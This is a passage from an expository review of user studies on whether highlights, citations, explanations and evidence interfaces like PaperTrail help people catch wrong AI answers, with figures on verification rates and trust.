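where *M* is the share of the model's answers that are right, *R* is the share of right answers that people accept, and *W* is the share of wrong answers that they reject. With the students' figures, highlights raise *P* whenever the model is right more than about 75% of the time. The researchers estimate an average gain of 3.3 points across 17 sets of questions, because the models answered most of those questions correctly.

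If a model is right 90% of the time, highlights would raise checkers' accuracy from 78.2% to 81.5%. But checkers would also wrongly accept more errors, 4.5 per 100 answers instead of 2.8, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong would rise from 3.8% to 5.6%. A student checking homework might accept that in return for a faster check, but an engineer checking a maintenance manual should not.

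Nguyen and colleagues reproduce several wrong answers that students accepted. In one, the question was how many field goals a football player kicked in the fourth quarter. The passage described three, but the model highlighted two, left the third unhighlighted nearby, and answered "two". A student who compared the highlights with the answer would find that they agreed.

In another case, a festival cost 420, a club would pay a fifth of it, and the organiser already had 90. The model highlighted the right facts but didn't subtract the club's share, and answered 330 instead of 246. In a third, it multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. The highlights showed where the numbers came from, but the errors were in what the model did with them. A highlight can't help with such errors, and may draw attention away from the step that needs checking.

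### A whole document, three passages or an explanation

The most useful comparison for retrieval systems comes from Irons and colleagues at Australia's national science agency. They studied a common task in research and law, in which an AI extracts facts from documents into a table and a person checks each entry.

The documents were three articles about endangered animals, written for the general public. For each one, the AI had filled in five fields: the location of the study, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. The researchers had a model write a plausible wrong version of each answer, then edited it to match the right one in style and detail. For a study in Scotland, the wrong location was Alberta, Canada. On average, 30% of the answers people saw were wrong.

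The 162 participants, recruited online in the United States, each judged 15 answers. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups of 54, who could check the answers against different material:

- **Full document.** People could open, scroll and search the whole article as a PDF.
- **Passages.** People saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer and the name of the field in a keyword search. They couldn't open the article.
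- **Explanation.** People saw a model's explanation of the answer. They couldn't open the article either.

The paper gives overall accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted. Together, these determine how people did on right and wrong answers. Let *R* be the share of right answers they accepted and *W* the share of wrong answers they rejected. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, then

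accuracy = 0.7*R* + 0.3*W*

acceptance = 0.7*R* + 0.3(1 − *W*)

Subtracting one from the other gives *W* = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6. For the explanation group, this is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 40%.

| | Full document | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
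| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

People with explanations missed more than half of the errors. In every 100 answers, they would have missed about 18 errors, compared with 8 for people with the full document and 6 for people with passages. Irons and colleagues found that the explanation group did significantly worse on wrong answers than either other group. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so a study that reported only time and average accuracy would have favoured the explanations.

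The passages cut checking time by 28%, with no sign that people missed more errors. The calculated share of wrong answers caught was slightly higher with passages than with the full document, but the paper reports no significant difference. But people with passages rejected about 11 in every 100 right answers, compared with 6 for people with the full document. Whether the time saved is worth the extra rejections depends on the work. Someone who rejects a right answer usually has to look it up again, while an error they accept may stay in the table permanently.

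The way the search worked may explain both results. For the answer "Alberta, Canada", it looked for paragraphs that shared words with that answer and with "location of the study". The article was about Scotland, so the search could only return paragraphs that didn't mention Alberta, which gave readers good reason to reject the answer. But readers had the same reason to reject a correct answer if the search missed the right paragraph. Irons and colleagues similarly speculate that people tended to reject an answer when the passages weren't enough to confirm it.

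### Why the explanations did harm

The researchers told people that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. But they used the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, to extract the answers and to write the explanations, and they prompted it to "justify why this answer is appropriate". For some wrong answers, the model instead explained why the answer was wrong, and the researchers left those explanations in. Usually, though, people were reading an argument for the answer that they believed was an independent check. The result is a strong warning about one-sided explanations, but a model told to look for errors might do much less harm.

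People could not tell from their own impressions that something was wrong. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgments, at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5, and trusted the material they had for checking about equally. But the explanation group had more trust in the AI that had written the answers, averaging 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups. Across all participants, those who trusted that AI more also accepted more of its answers. The explanations seem to have made the answers more believable, even though people did not find the explanations themselves especially believable.

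Irons and colleagues relate this to research on automation. Software that gathers information tends to help people, but when it also recommends a decision, they are less likely to notice its errors because they stop engaging with the task. They also describe a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, in which people accepted false claims more often when a model had defended them. Explanations that argue both for and against a claim may reduce this effect but don't remove it.

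The study is a limited guide to designing highlights. The passages were whole paragraphs with no marked words, and people couldn't see the text around them. Each group had only one kind of help, so the study didn't test a highlight inside the open document, which might combine the speed of the passages with the context of the full article. The researchers discarded results for articles where people hadn't opened the help provided or had finished in under 30 seconds. The participants were members of the public doing a 17-minute task, and professional checkers may be harder to persuade.

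### Answers that need several passages

A reader can check that a study took place in Scotland from one sentence, but may need figures from several paragraphs to check its main finding. The right answer for the Scottish study was that feeding predators had cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The wrong answer was that breeding success had risen by 35% and predator sightings had dropped by 70%.

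Irons and colleagues compared short answers (location and technology) with complex ones (threats, findings and recommendations). For short answers, accuracy was about the same whether people had the full document, passages or explanations. For complex answers, people with the full document were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.08).

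The explanation group also accepted far more of the complex answers than the other groups, while the passage group accepted fewer than the full-document group. The researchers describe these comparisons as exploratory. They cover only five fields in three articles, so the differences may reflect something about those fields other than complexity. But the pattern is plausible, since three paragraphs are more likely to omit some of the evidence for a long answer. Irons and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Butcher and colleagues, in which people given retrieved passages worked faster than those given the full text but missed more of the key information.

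Evidence from long summaries also suggests that the type of answer matters. Krishna and colleagues had professionals check summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, and tested whether linking parts of each summary to matching sentences in the source helped. The links were useful only when the summary was mostly correct or copied much of its wording from the source. An error may have no matching sentence, and heavy rewording makes a match harder to find, so such links would be least useful for the summaries that most need checking.

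Judging smaller units did help. When the professionals scored each clause of a summary separately instead of giving the whole summary one score, their scores varied less from person to person, with the average standard deviation falling from 14.0 to 7.8 on a 100-point scale. Closer agreement doesn't prove the scores were more accurate, but a checker who has to judge "after twelve months of service" separately can't overlook it just because the rest of the sentence is right.

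A system can also let the checker decide how much evidence she needs. For example, to refute the claim that *Telos* is an album by a band formed in New York City, she needs both a sentence identifying the band as Forevermore and one stating that Forevermore formed in Indianapolis. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had a model rank all the available sentences, choosing each one based on those it had already picked. Readers saw the sentences in that order and stopped when they had read enough.

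For comparison, the study used a fixed set of sentences that a model had selected. Its only participants were five computer science students from the researchers' own university, who judged 100 claims.

| | Ranked sentences | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong verdicts | 1% | 3% |
| Undecided | 5% | 23% |
| Sentences read, on average | 2.48 | 3.85 |

Most of the improvement came from people who would otherwise have been unable to decide. With the fixed selection, they couldn't ask for more when a sentence was missing. The study doesn't compare either method with a plain document. These figures also combine true and false claims, so they don't show whether ranking helps people find errors.

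Ranking also gets harder as a claim needs more evidence. Alt and colleagues scored rankings on a scale where 1 means the reader gets enough evidence as early as possible. When GPT-4o chose the sentences one at a time, the score was 0.94 for claims that needed one sentence and 0.51 for those that needed three or more. Even with a good ranking, someone checking a long answer may have to read for some time, and still needs access to the full document.

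### Which features help and which do harm

Highlighting the right passage saves time in nearly all of these studies. Whether people still miss errors seems to depend on whether the display can show text that contradicts the answer.

| What people saw | Could it disagree with a wrong answer? | Time saved | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers linked to a table (Torroba Hennigen and colleagues) | Yes, the label and the cell showed the mismatch | 21% | No difference |
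| Three retrieved paragraphs (Irons and colleagues) | Yes, they came straight from the article | 28% | About 81%, compared with 74% |
| Facts that the model marked (Nguyen and colleagues) | Rarely, the model marked the facts it had used | 24% | 55%, compared with 72% |
| An explanation (Irons and colleagues) | Sometimes, but the prompt asked for a justification | 45% | About 40%, compared with 74% |

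In the field-goal question, the model left the same kick out of its highlights and its answer, so comparing the two couldn't reveal the mistake. The keyword search in the study by Irons and colleagues didn't depend on the model to choose passages. It used the wrong answer as its query, but it could only return text from the article.

None of these experiments varied this feature on its own, and the studies differ in many other ways. For example, Nguyen and colleagues imposed a time limit, and many of the errors in their study were reasoning errors that no highlight would have exposed. A direct test would give people the same wrong answers with two kinds of highlight, one chosen by the model that wrote the answers and one chosen by a separate program that also looks for contrary evidence.

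Poor highlights can mislead people even when they are chosen independently. In the main experiment by Ramírez and colleagues, the bad highlights misled workers even though people had chosen them. The researchers found clear time savings only when at least about two thirds of the texts had useful highlights. They recommend showing a highlight only when the system is confident in it, or combining the choices of several people or programs. When they combined several people's highlights, a few bad ones had less effect, and workers' F1 on all three questions was slightly higher than without highlights.

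A system can also highlight its own likely errors. *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that coloured quotations by how well they matched their sources. Of the 84 quotations it flagged as doubtful, 79 were wrong. The 26 professionals in the study were editing scripts and had not been told to judge answers, but they paid more attention to the weakest matches.

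A highlight in the 2022 handbook is especially likely to mislead the person checking the company's answers, because the highlighted text matches the wrong answer, "16 weeks". Seeing the current handbook's sentence beside it would give her a reason to check the dates.

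## Do people check when sources are shown?

In the experiments on checking, people compared answers with sources because researchers had asked them to. The employee is just trying to plan her leave, and nobody has asked her to check the assistant's figure against the handbook. If she doesn't open the handbook, the highlight can still affect her, because it suggests that the handbook supports the figure.

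### Reassurance or scrutiny

Sceptics think visible sources mostly provide reassurance. A citation looks like evidence even if nobody opens it, and opening it takes effort. If citations make right and wrong answers equally convincing, and hardly anyone reads the sources, a company could make its assistant more transparent and its employees less careful. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues) starts from a related idea of the philosopher Annette Baier, that trusting someone means monitoring them less. A customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't supervise the repair, and may be reassured enough by knowing that they could.

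In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight regular chatbot users aged 16 to 29. One said that a link made it seem as if the chatbot had done research. Another took a high-confidence label to mean that the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

Defenders of visible sources reply that a few careful readers can help everybody. If one employee in twenty opens the 2022 handbook and notices the date, she can tell the personnel department, which can remove the old file. She couldn't do that if the assistant hid its sources. Defenders also see low rates of checking as a design problem, since people might check more often if it took two seconds instead of two minutes.

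Whether showing a source helps depends largely on what people would have done without it. Suppose 100 employees get the outdated answer of 16 weeks. With no source shown, 20 of them ask a colleague and learn the right figure. With a highlight, 10 open the handbook and notice its date, but only 5 ask a colleague because the highlight reassures people. At most 15 employees now find the error, so the highlight has done harm. If 15 still asked a colleague, up to 25 would find it. The studies below measure some of these effects, but none measures all of them in ordinary use.

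### Clicks, and what they miss

The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, published that July. They clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of their visits to search pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, and on 15% of visits to search pages without a summary. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question than others. The figures also predate Google's 2026 changes to its links.

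Ding and colleagues recorded a less demanding kind of check, moving the mouse over a numbered citation to see its web address. In March 2024, 303 people recruited online each asked a chatbot that ran on ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Depending on the group, the answers came with no citation, one or five. People checked citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one.

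A web address alone doesn't show whether the page supports the statement, so the true rate of checking in this experiment was probably below 9.8%. People shown five citations were more likely to check, perhaps only because they had more citation numbers to point at.

If the assistant prints the handbook's sentence and its date beside the answer, the employee can check the answer against them without clicking, so a missing click is little evidence that she didn't check. If the interface shows only a link, a missing click means she didn't read the source through that link, but she may have known the rule already or looked it up elsewhere. A click doesn't prove that she checked either, since she might have opened the handbook to find the application form. Readers of Google's summaries usually have to click a link to see the full source, so Pew's 1% is fairly good evidence that few of them compare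 a summary with its sources.

### What users say next

People can also check an answer by questioning the chatbot. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines 489,283 exchanges, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The exchanges came from a collection of conversations that users had shared publicly and a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to make available for research.

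Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 exchanges where it contained something to check and the user engaged with it. A language model labelled each user's message as checking (asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?"), challenging (disputing the answer or offering a correction), or accepting (carrying on without doing either).

That rate is far above Pew's 1%, but it measures something else. The records don't include clicks, so a user who opened a source, found it satisfactory and moved on counts as accepting. The figure also leaves out everyone who read an answer and closed the window. People may be more likely to share a conversation publicly if it contains an argument, which would raise the rate.

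To find out which features of an answer go with checking, Biswas and Lin computed a relative risk ratio for each feature:

ratio = [P(check) / P(accept) with the feature] / [P(check) / P(accept) without it]

The researchers computed the same ratio for challenging, and adjusted both ratios for topic, answer length, stage of the conversation, and model or platform. If 10 users check for every 70 who accept without the feature, a ratio of 1.10 means 11 check for every 70 who accept with it.

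| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Suggestion that the user verify something | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Users questioned answers with web addresses more often than answers without them. They also checked and challenged answers more often when the answers invoked research or experts. These findings are the opposite of what one would expect if sources simply made people less critical. But the study can't show that the links caused the questions, because a user who has just demanded a source is likely to get a link in the next answer and is already inclined to question it.

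The records are also missing many links that users saw. Perplexity normally cites its sources, but only 0.5% of its answers in the records contain an explicit web address. Of the Perplexity answers with wording that resembles a citation, 39.8% have no source at all in the released data. Many answers counted as having no link may therefore have shown one to users. The missing links also affect the study's finding that 31.9% of answers invoke an outside authority while only 1.5% come with a source that the reader could inspect.

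The task (the topic, type of request and stage of the conversation) predicted users' reactions better than the features of the answer did, but neither predicted them well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the task scored 0.592 and the answer's features scored 0.551. The link between uncertain wording and checking, rather than challenging, was clearest in technical help, where a user can often try a suggestion and come back with a question. In requests for information, refusals led more often to challenges.

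Checking was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) and requests for information (12.4%) than in writing tasks (5.2%). Users often checked or challenged several times in a row, but most of this repetition remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the exchanges within each conversation. The repetition therefore occurs mainly because some conversations are sceptical throughout, and only to a small extent because one doubt leads to another. This fits the defenders' view that a minority of users check a great deal.

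One reviewer confirmed 89% of a sample of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed, so the true rates could be higher.

People describe themselves as more careful than any of these records suggest. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified answers, and 14 said they always did. Looking up more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common methods. But respondents averaged 3.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the midpoint, when asked whether they assumed answers were accurate unless proven otherwise.

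| What counts as checking | Rate |
|---|---|
| Clicking a link in an AI summary (Pew) | 1% of visits |
| Moving the mouse over a citation (Ding and colleagues) | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Questioning or disputing an answer in the next message (Biswas and Lin) | 28.7% of relevant exchanges |
| Saying that one verifies answers at least sometimes (Warren and colleagues) | 96% of respondents |

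These figures are compatible, since somebody who checks one answer in a hundred can truthfully say that she sometimes checks. People may also check mainly when an answer matters to them, which none of the averages reflects. In the survey, 38.9% said an important or high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check.

### Effects on trust

For the sceptics to be right, sources must also raise trust among people who don't read them. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust about as much as five.

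For some participants, Ding and colleagues replaced the citations with random ones taken from other people's questions. They report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. This increase seems to have depended on people not checking the citations. When people checked a random citation, they rated their trust in the answer at 7.55 on average, statistically no different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

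People also generally gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Ding and colleagues take this as support for Baier's idea, since people who doubt an answer have more reason to check it. But participants rated the answers after they could check the citations, so an unconvincing address may have caused the doubt. Both effects could be present, and only an experiment that randomly assigns people to check or not could separate them.

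Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, compared citations with highlights. They showed 104 employees of a technology company an answer about Beyoncé's films in which roughly half of the statements were wrong. One error was calling the comedy *Austin Powers in Goldmember* a documentary. The Wikipedia paragraph that contradicted the answer was on the same screen, so participants could check it without clicking.

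Participants used scales from 1 to 7 to rate first a plain version, then six versions that marked how accurate each part of the answer was, and finally two that marked sources. One of the last two put reference numbers in the answer, and the other used graded highlights to show which parts of the source the answer came from.

| Version | Trust in the AI | Ease of judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.63 | 4.29 |
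| Reference numbers | 3.40 | 3.81 |
| Graded highlights | 3.23 | 3.81 |

Both kinds of source marking raised participants' trust in a system whose answer was half wrong. Participants also found the answer harder to judge with the markings, which they said overwhelmed and distracted them. Do and colleagues still recommend either design for building trust, but suggest removing the markings where ease of checking matters more. For readers who want to avoid errors, the results are a reason not to use either design.

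The order of the versions weakens the result for trust. Everyone saw the plain version first, and people trusted all eight marked versions more, including those that coloured the errors red. Some of the rise may have occurred because the system seemed to make more effort, or because people were rating repeatedly. A general rise in ratings over time wouldn't explain why ratings for ease of judging fell, although fatigue might. The study also used only one answer, and it asked people how easy the check felt without measuring how well they did it.

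The versions that marked accuracy had a more useful effect. Seventeen of the 104 participants had rated the plain answer as fairly accurate, even with the source beside it. Their trust fell when colours marked the errors, while trust rose among the others, most of whom had already noticed problems. A warning on a doubtful statement can therefore lower trust where it is too high. However, the researchers assigned the accuracy scores by hand, and software that scored statements automatically would make mistakes.

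### When people learn whether the answer was right

The largest experiment found much weaker effects. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about how to care for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw a wrong version, such as advice to water the plant every day or to start the drug at five times the recommended dose. Below the answer, participants saw a confidence label or percentage, a row of source icons, source icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed, or nothing.

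Trust was slightly higher with source icons and simple confidence labels than with percentages, by about 0.15 standard deviations. No other difference in trust between the versions was significant, so source icons didn't clearly increase trust compared with showing nothing. Once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the type of label made no significant difference to trust, but participants trusted right answers far more than wrong ones, by 1.9 standard deviations.

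Labels can still do harm. A source icon is of no further use to someone who knows the answer is wrong, but the employee won't find out before she plans her leave, so the ratings from before the announcement are closer to her situation. In those, people rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. The gap between answers labeled high confidence and low confidence was almost the same (3.77 compared with 3.62), although the labels had no connection with whether the answers were right. Trust also fell especially sharply when a confident answer turned out to be wrong.

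The screenshots had no working links, so participants couldn't check the sources. They also made no decision based on the answer. The experiment therefore measures first impressions, and it may understate how much a source can help a reader who opens it.

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found that a different kind of display, explanations shown with the answers, had a large effect on which answers people trusted. They gave crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question, one that drew on relevant passages and one that either covered only one aspect of the topic or came from what the model had learned in training. The workers said which answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again. They favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and 165 with them.

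The explanations told workers outright that a weaker answer had no traceable origin or missed important points, while better answers came with supporting passages or a note that they covered the topic broadly. The result shows that many people will act on a plain warning, but it is weak evidence of whether they read passages. Even with the warnings, workers failed to favour the better answer in 135 comparisons. Some preferred clear, practical advice, and some thought that sources didn't matter for questions of opinion. The study also had only 21 workers, and six of them completed every task, supplying 180 of the 300 comparisons.

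### Effects on reliance

Higher trust does no harm if people still reject wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. They wrote Theta's responses in advance with the help of ChatGPT and Perplexity, varying whether the answer was right, whether it came with supporting details, and whether it had links that people could open.

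Supporting details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than supporting details did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. This is the best evidence against the sceptics because it measures what people did with the answers and separates reliance on right answers from reliance on wrong ones.

The same experiment supports part of the sceptics' case. When sources were shown, people were more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask Theta a follow-up question, like the employee who sees a highlight and doesn't ask her colleague. In this experiment, the benefit of the sources outweighed any such loss. But the participants had a question to get right and could open the links in a few seconds. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on AI-assisted search in which people rarely clicked the links. People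 are much less likely to catch a wrong answer if they don't open the sources.

Inconsistencies in an answer also reduced over-reliance. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictory statements, and people relied on those answers less. A reader can notice a contradiction without opening a source. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that systems provide accurate sources and point out inconsistencies.

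### PaperTrail: less trust, similar editing

If people trust cited answers too readily, showing them more precise evidence might make them more careful. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface built for this purpose and tested on researchers at NASA.

PaperTrail helps people ask questions about a set of scientific papers. Beforehand, a language model lists the claims in each paragraph of the papers, and software finds sentences that may provide evidence for each claim. When a user asks a question, one model writes an answer and another splits the answer into claims. The system then selects the papers' claims that are relevant to the question and matches them with the answer's claims. Matched claims appear on blue-green cards, and relevant claims that the answer left out appear on red ones. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer included.

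For the leave question, a blue-green card would show the handbook's claim about 20 weeks. If the assistant had left out the rule about twelve months of service, the rule should appear on a red card. Ordinary highlights can't show such an omission.

Each of the 26 participants used PaperTrail for one task and a simpler interface for the other, in random order. In the simpler interface, they could click a highlighted sentence in an answer to see the exact source text. The study therefore compared two ways of showing evidence and did not test whether showing evidence has an effect compared with showing none.

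In the first task, participants edited a 300-word AI draft that compared four papers about exploring Mars. In the second, they edited a draft that defended one of the papers against criticism. The researchers advised them to spend about 20 minutes on each. To measure reliance, Martin-Boyle and colleagues compared each draft with the edited version, ignoring most very common words:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (length of the longer version)

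A score of 1 means the participant changed nothing. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets. Trust, confidence and usability are ratings.

| Measure | Simpler interface | PaperTrail | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model | 4.22 (1.22) | 3.68 (1.24) | Yes |
| Reliance | 0.73 (0.21) | 0.75 (0.29) | No |
| Confidence in own edits and text | 4.27 (1.51) | 4.05 (1.58) | No |
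| Usability | 5.05 (1.08) | 4.48 (1.17) | Yes |
| Clicks on evidence | 8.26 (6.02) | 12.47 (14.96) | No |

People trusted the model less with PaperTrail than with the simpler interface, but changed about as much of the draft. With the simpler interface, people who trusted the model more also edited less (the correlation between trust and reliance was 0.57), while the correlation with PaperTrail was 0.06.

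### Why lower trust didn't change the editing

Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer several explanations, starting with a lack of time and attention. Participants had to learn a crowded interface, and PaperTrail took about 90 seconds on average to process a new question. More than half mentioned time pressure, and one said it led them to depend on the AI more. This could plausibly explain why participants edited lightly in general, but it explains less about the comparison between the interfaces, because both had the time limit and participants rated their mental workload almost equally (4.10 and 4.12).

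The second explanation is that people trusted PaperTrail itself even as they lost trust in the model. Someone who expects the interface to flag problems may leave an unflagged sentence alone. The researchers didn't measure trust in the interface separately, so they can't test this.

They also suggest that PaperTrail may have increased some people's trust and reduced others'. The wider spread of reliance scores and clicks fits this idea. However, the spread of trust ratings hardly changed, and it should have widened if trust had split this way.

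The researchers argue that people fall back on quick judgments when checking is laborious. They also point out that participants got no feedback on whether their edits had improved the text, and without feedback people can't learn which doubts are worth acting on.

The layout may also have limited PaperTrail's effect. PaperTrail marked the chatbot's answers, but the reliance score measured changes to a separate, unmarked draft. To use a red card, a participant had to ask a relevant question, notice the missing claim, find where it mattered in the draft and rewrite the sentence. Attaching the evidence to the draft might have had a larger effect.

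The fall in trust is also open to doubt. People who found an interface easier to use trusted the model more (correlations of 0.74 and 0.73), so annoyance with PaperTrail may have lowered the ratings. The red cards could have lowered trust in sound answers too, since any short answer leaves out many relevant claims.

### Could the study have detected a modest change?

Probably not. The published trust results imply that each person's two trust ratings had a correlation of about 0.63. If the two reliance scores were related as closely, the difference between them had a standard deviation of about 0.23. For 26 people, the smallest true difference that such a study would detect 80% of the time is then roughly

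2.9 × 0.23 / √26 ≈ 0.13

With the simpler interface, people changed the equivalent of 27% of the draft. PaperTrail would have had to raise this to about 40% for the study to have a good chance of detecting the increase. By the same rough calculation, the results are compatible with any true figure for PaperTrail between about 16% and 34%, so it may have increased editing by a quarter or reduced it. The range is wider if the two scores were less closely related than the trust ratings. The results make a very large increase unlikely, at least under these conditions.

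The amount of editing is an imperfect measure. A participant could correct a false claim by changing one word, or rewrite a whole paragraph without improving it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the edited texts, so the study doesn't show whether people removed more errors with PaperTrail. They also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, for reasons including rushing through the tasks without using the features, entering gibberish and giving up on the slow system. Rushing is common in ordinary work, so busy employees would probably look at the evidence less than the remaining participants did.

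### Making a check cheaper

PaperTrail gave people more to look at, but users tend to ask for less work. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said she would click on a source, but probably not if she was in a hurry, because she would then have to check the information herself. The interviewees preferred evidence that opened inside the conversation over pop-up windows, and liked short extracts that showed exactly which words the chatbot had used. Warren and colleagues also cite a fact-checking experiment in which people engaged more with evidence when they could open it in place.

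Most research systems don't offer this. Schreieder and colleagues found citations in the running text in 62% of the papers they reviewed, and note that highlights and quotations let readers identify the supporting words directly. For the employee, the easiest useful check would be to read the handbook's sentence, the next sentence, which contains its condition, and the year, all printed under the answer. She could read all three without clicking, though the study of Beyoncé's films shows that some people overlook a contradiction even when the source is in front of them.

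Martin-Boyle and colleagues propose showing a plain link for simple questions and the full set of cards for complex or disputed ones. This would spare people effort where an error is unlikely, but the software would have to recognise the difficult cases. The question about parental leave looks simple, so a system might show only a plain link to the 2022 handbook, and the employee would have to discover the problem herself.
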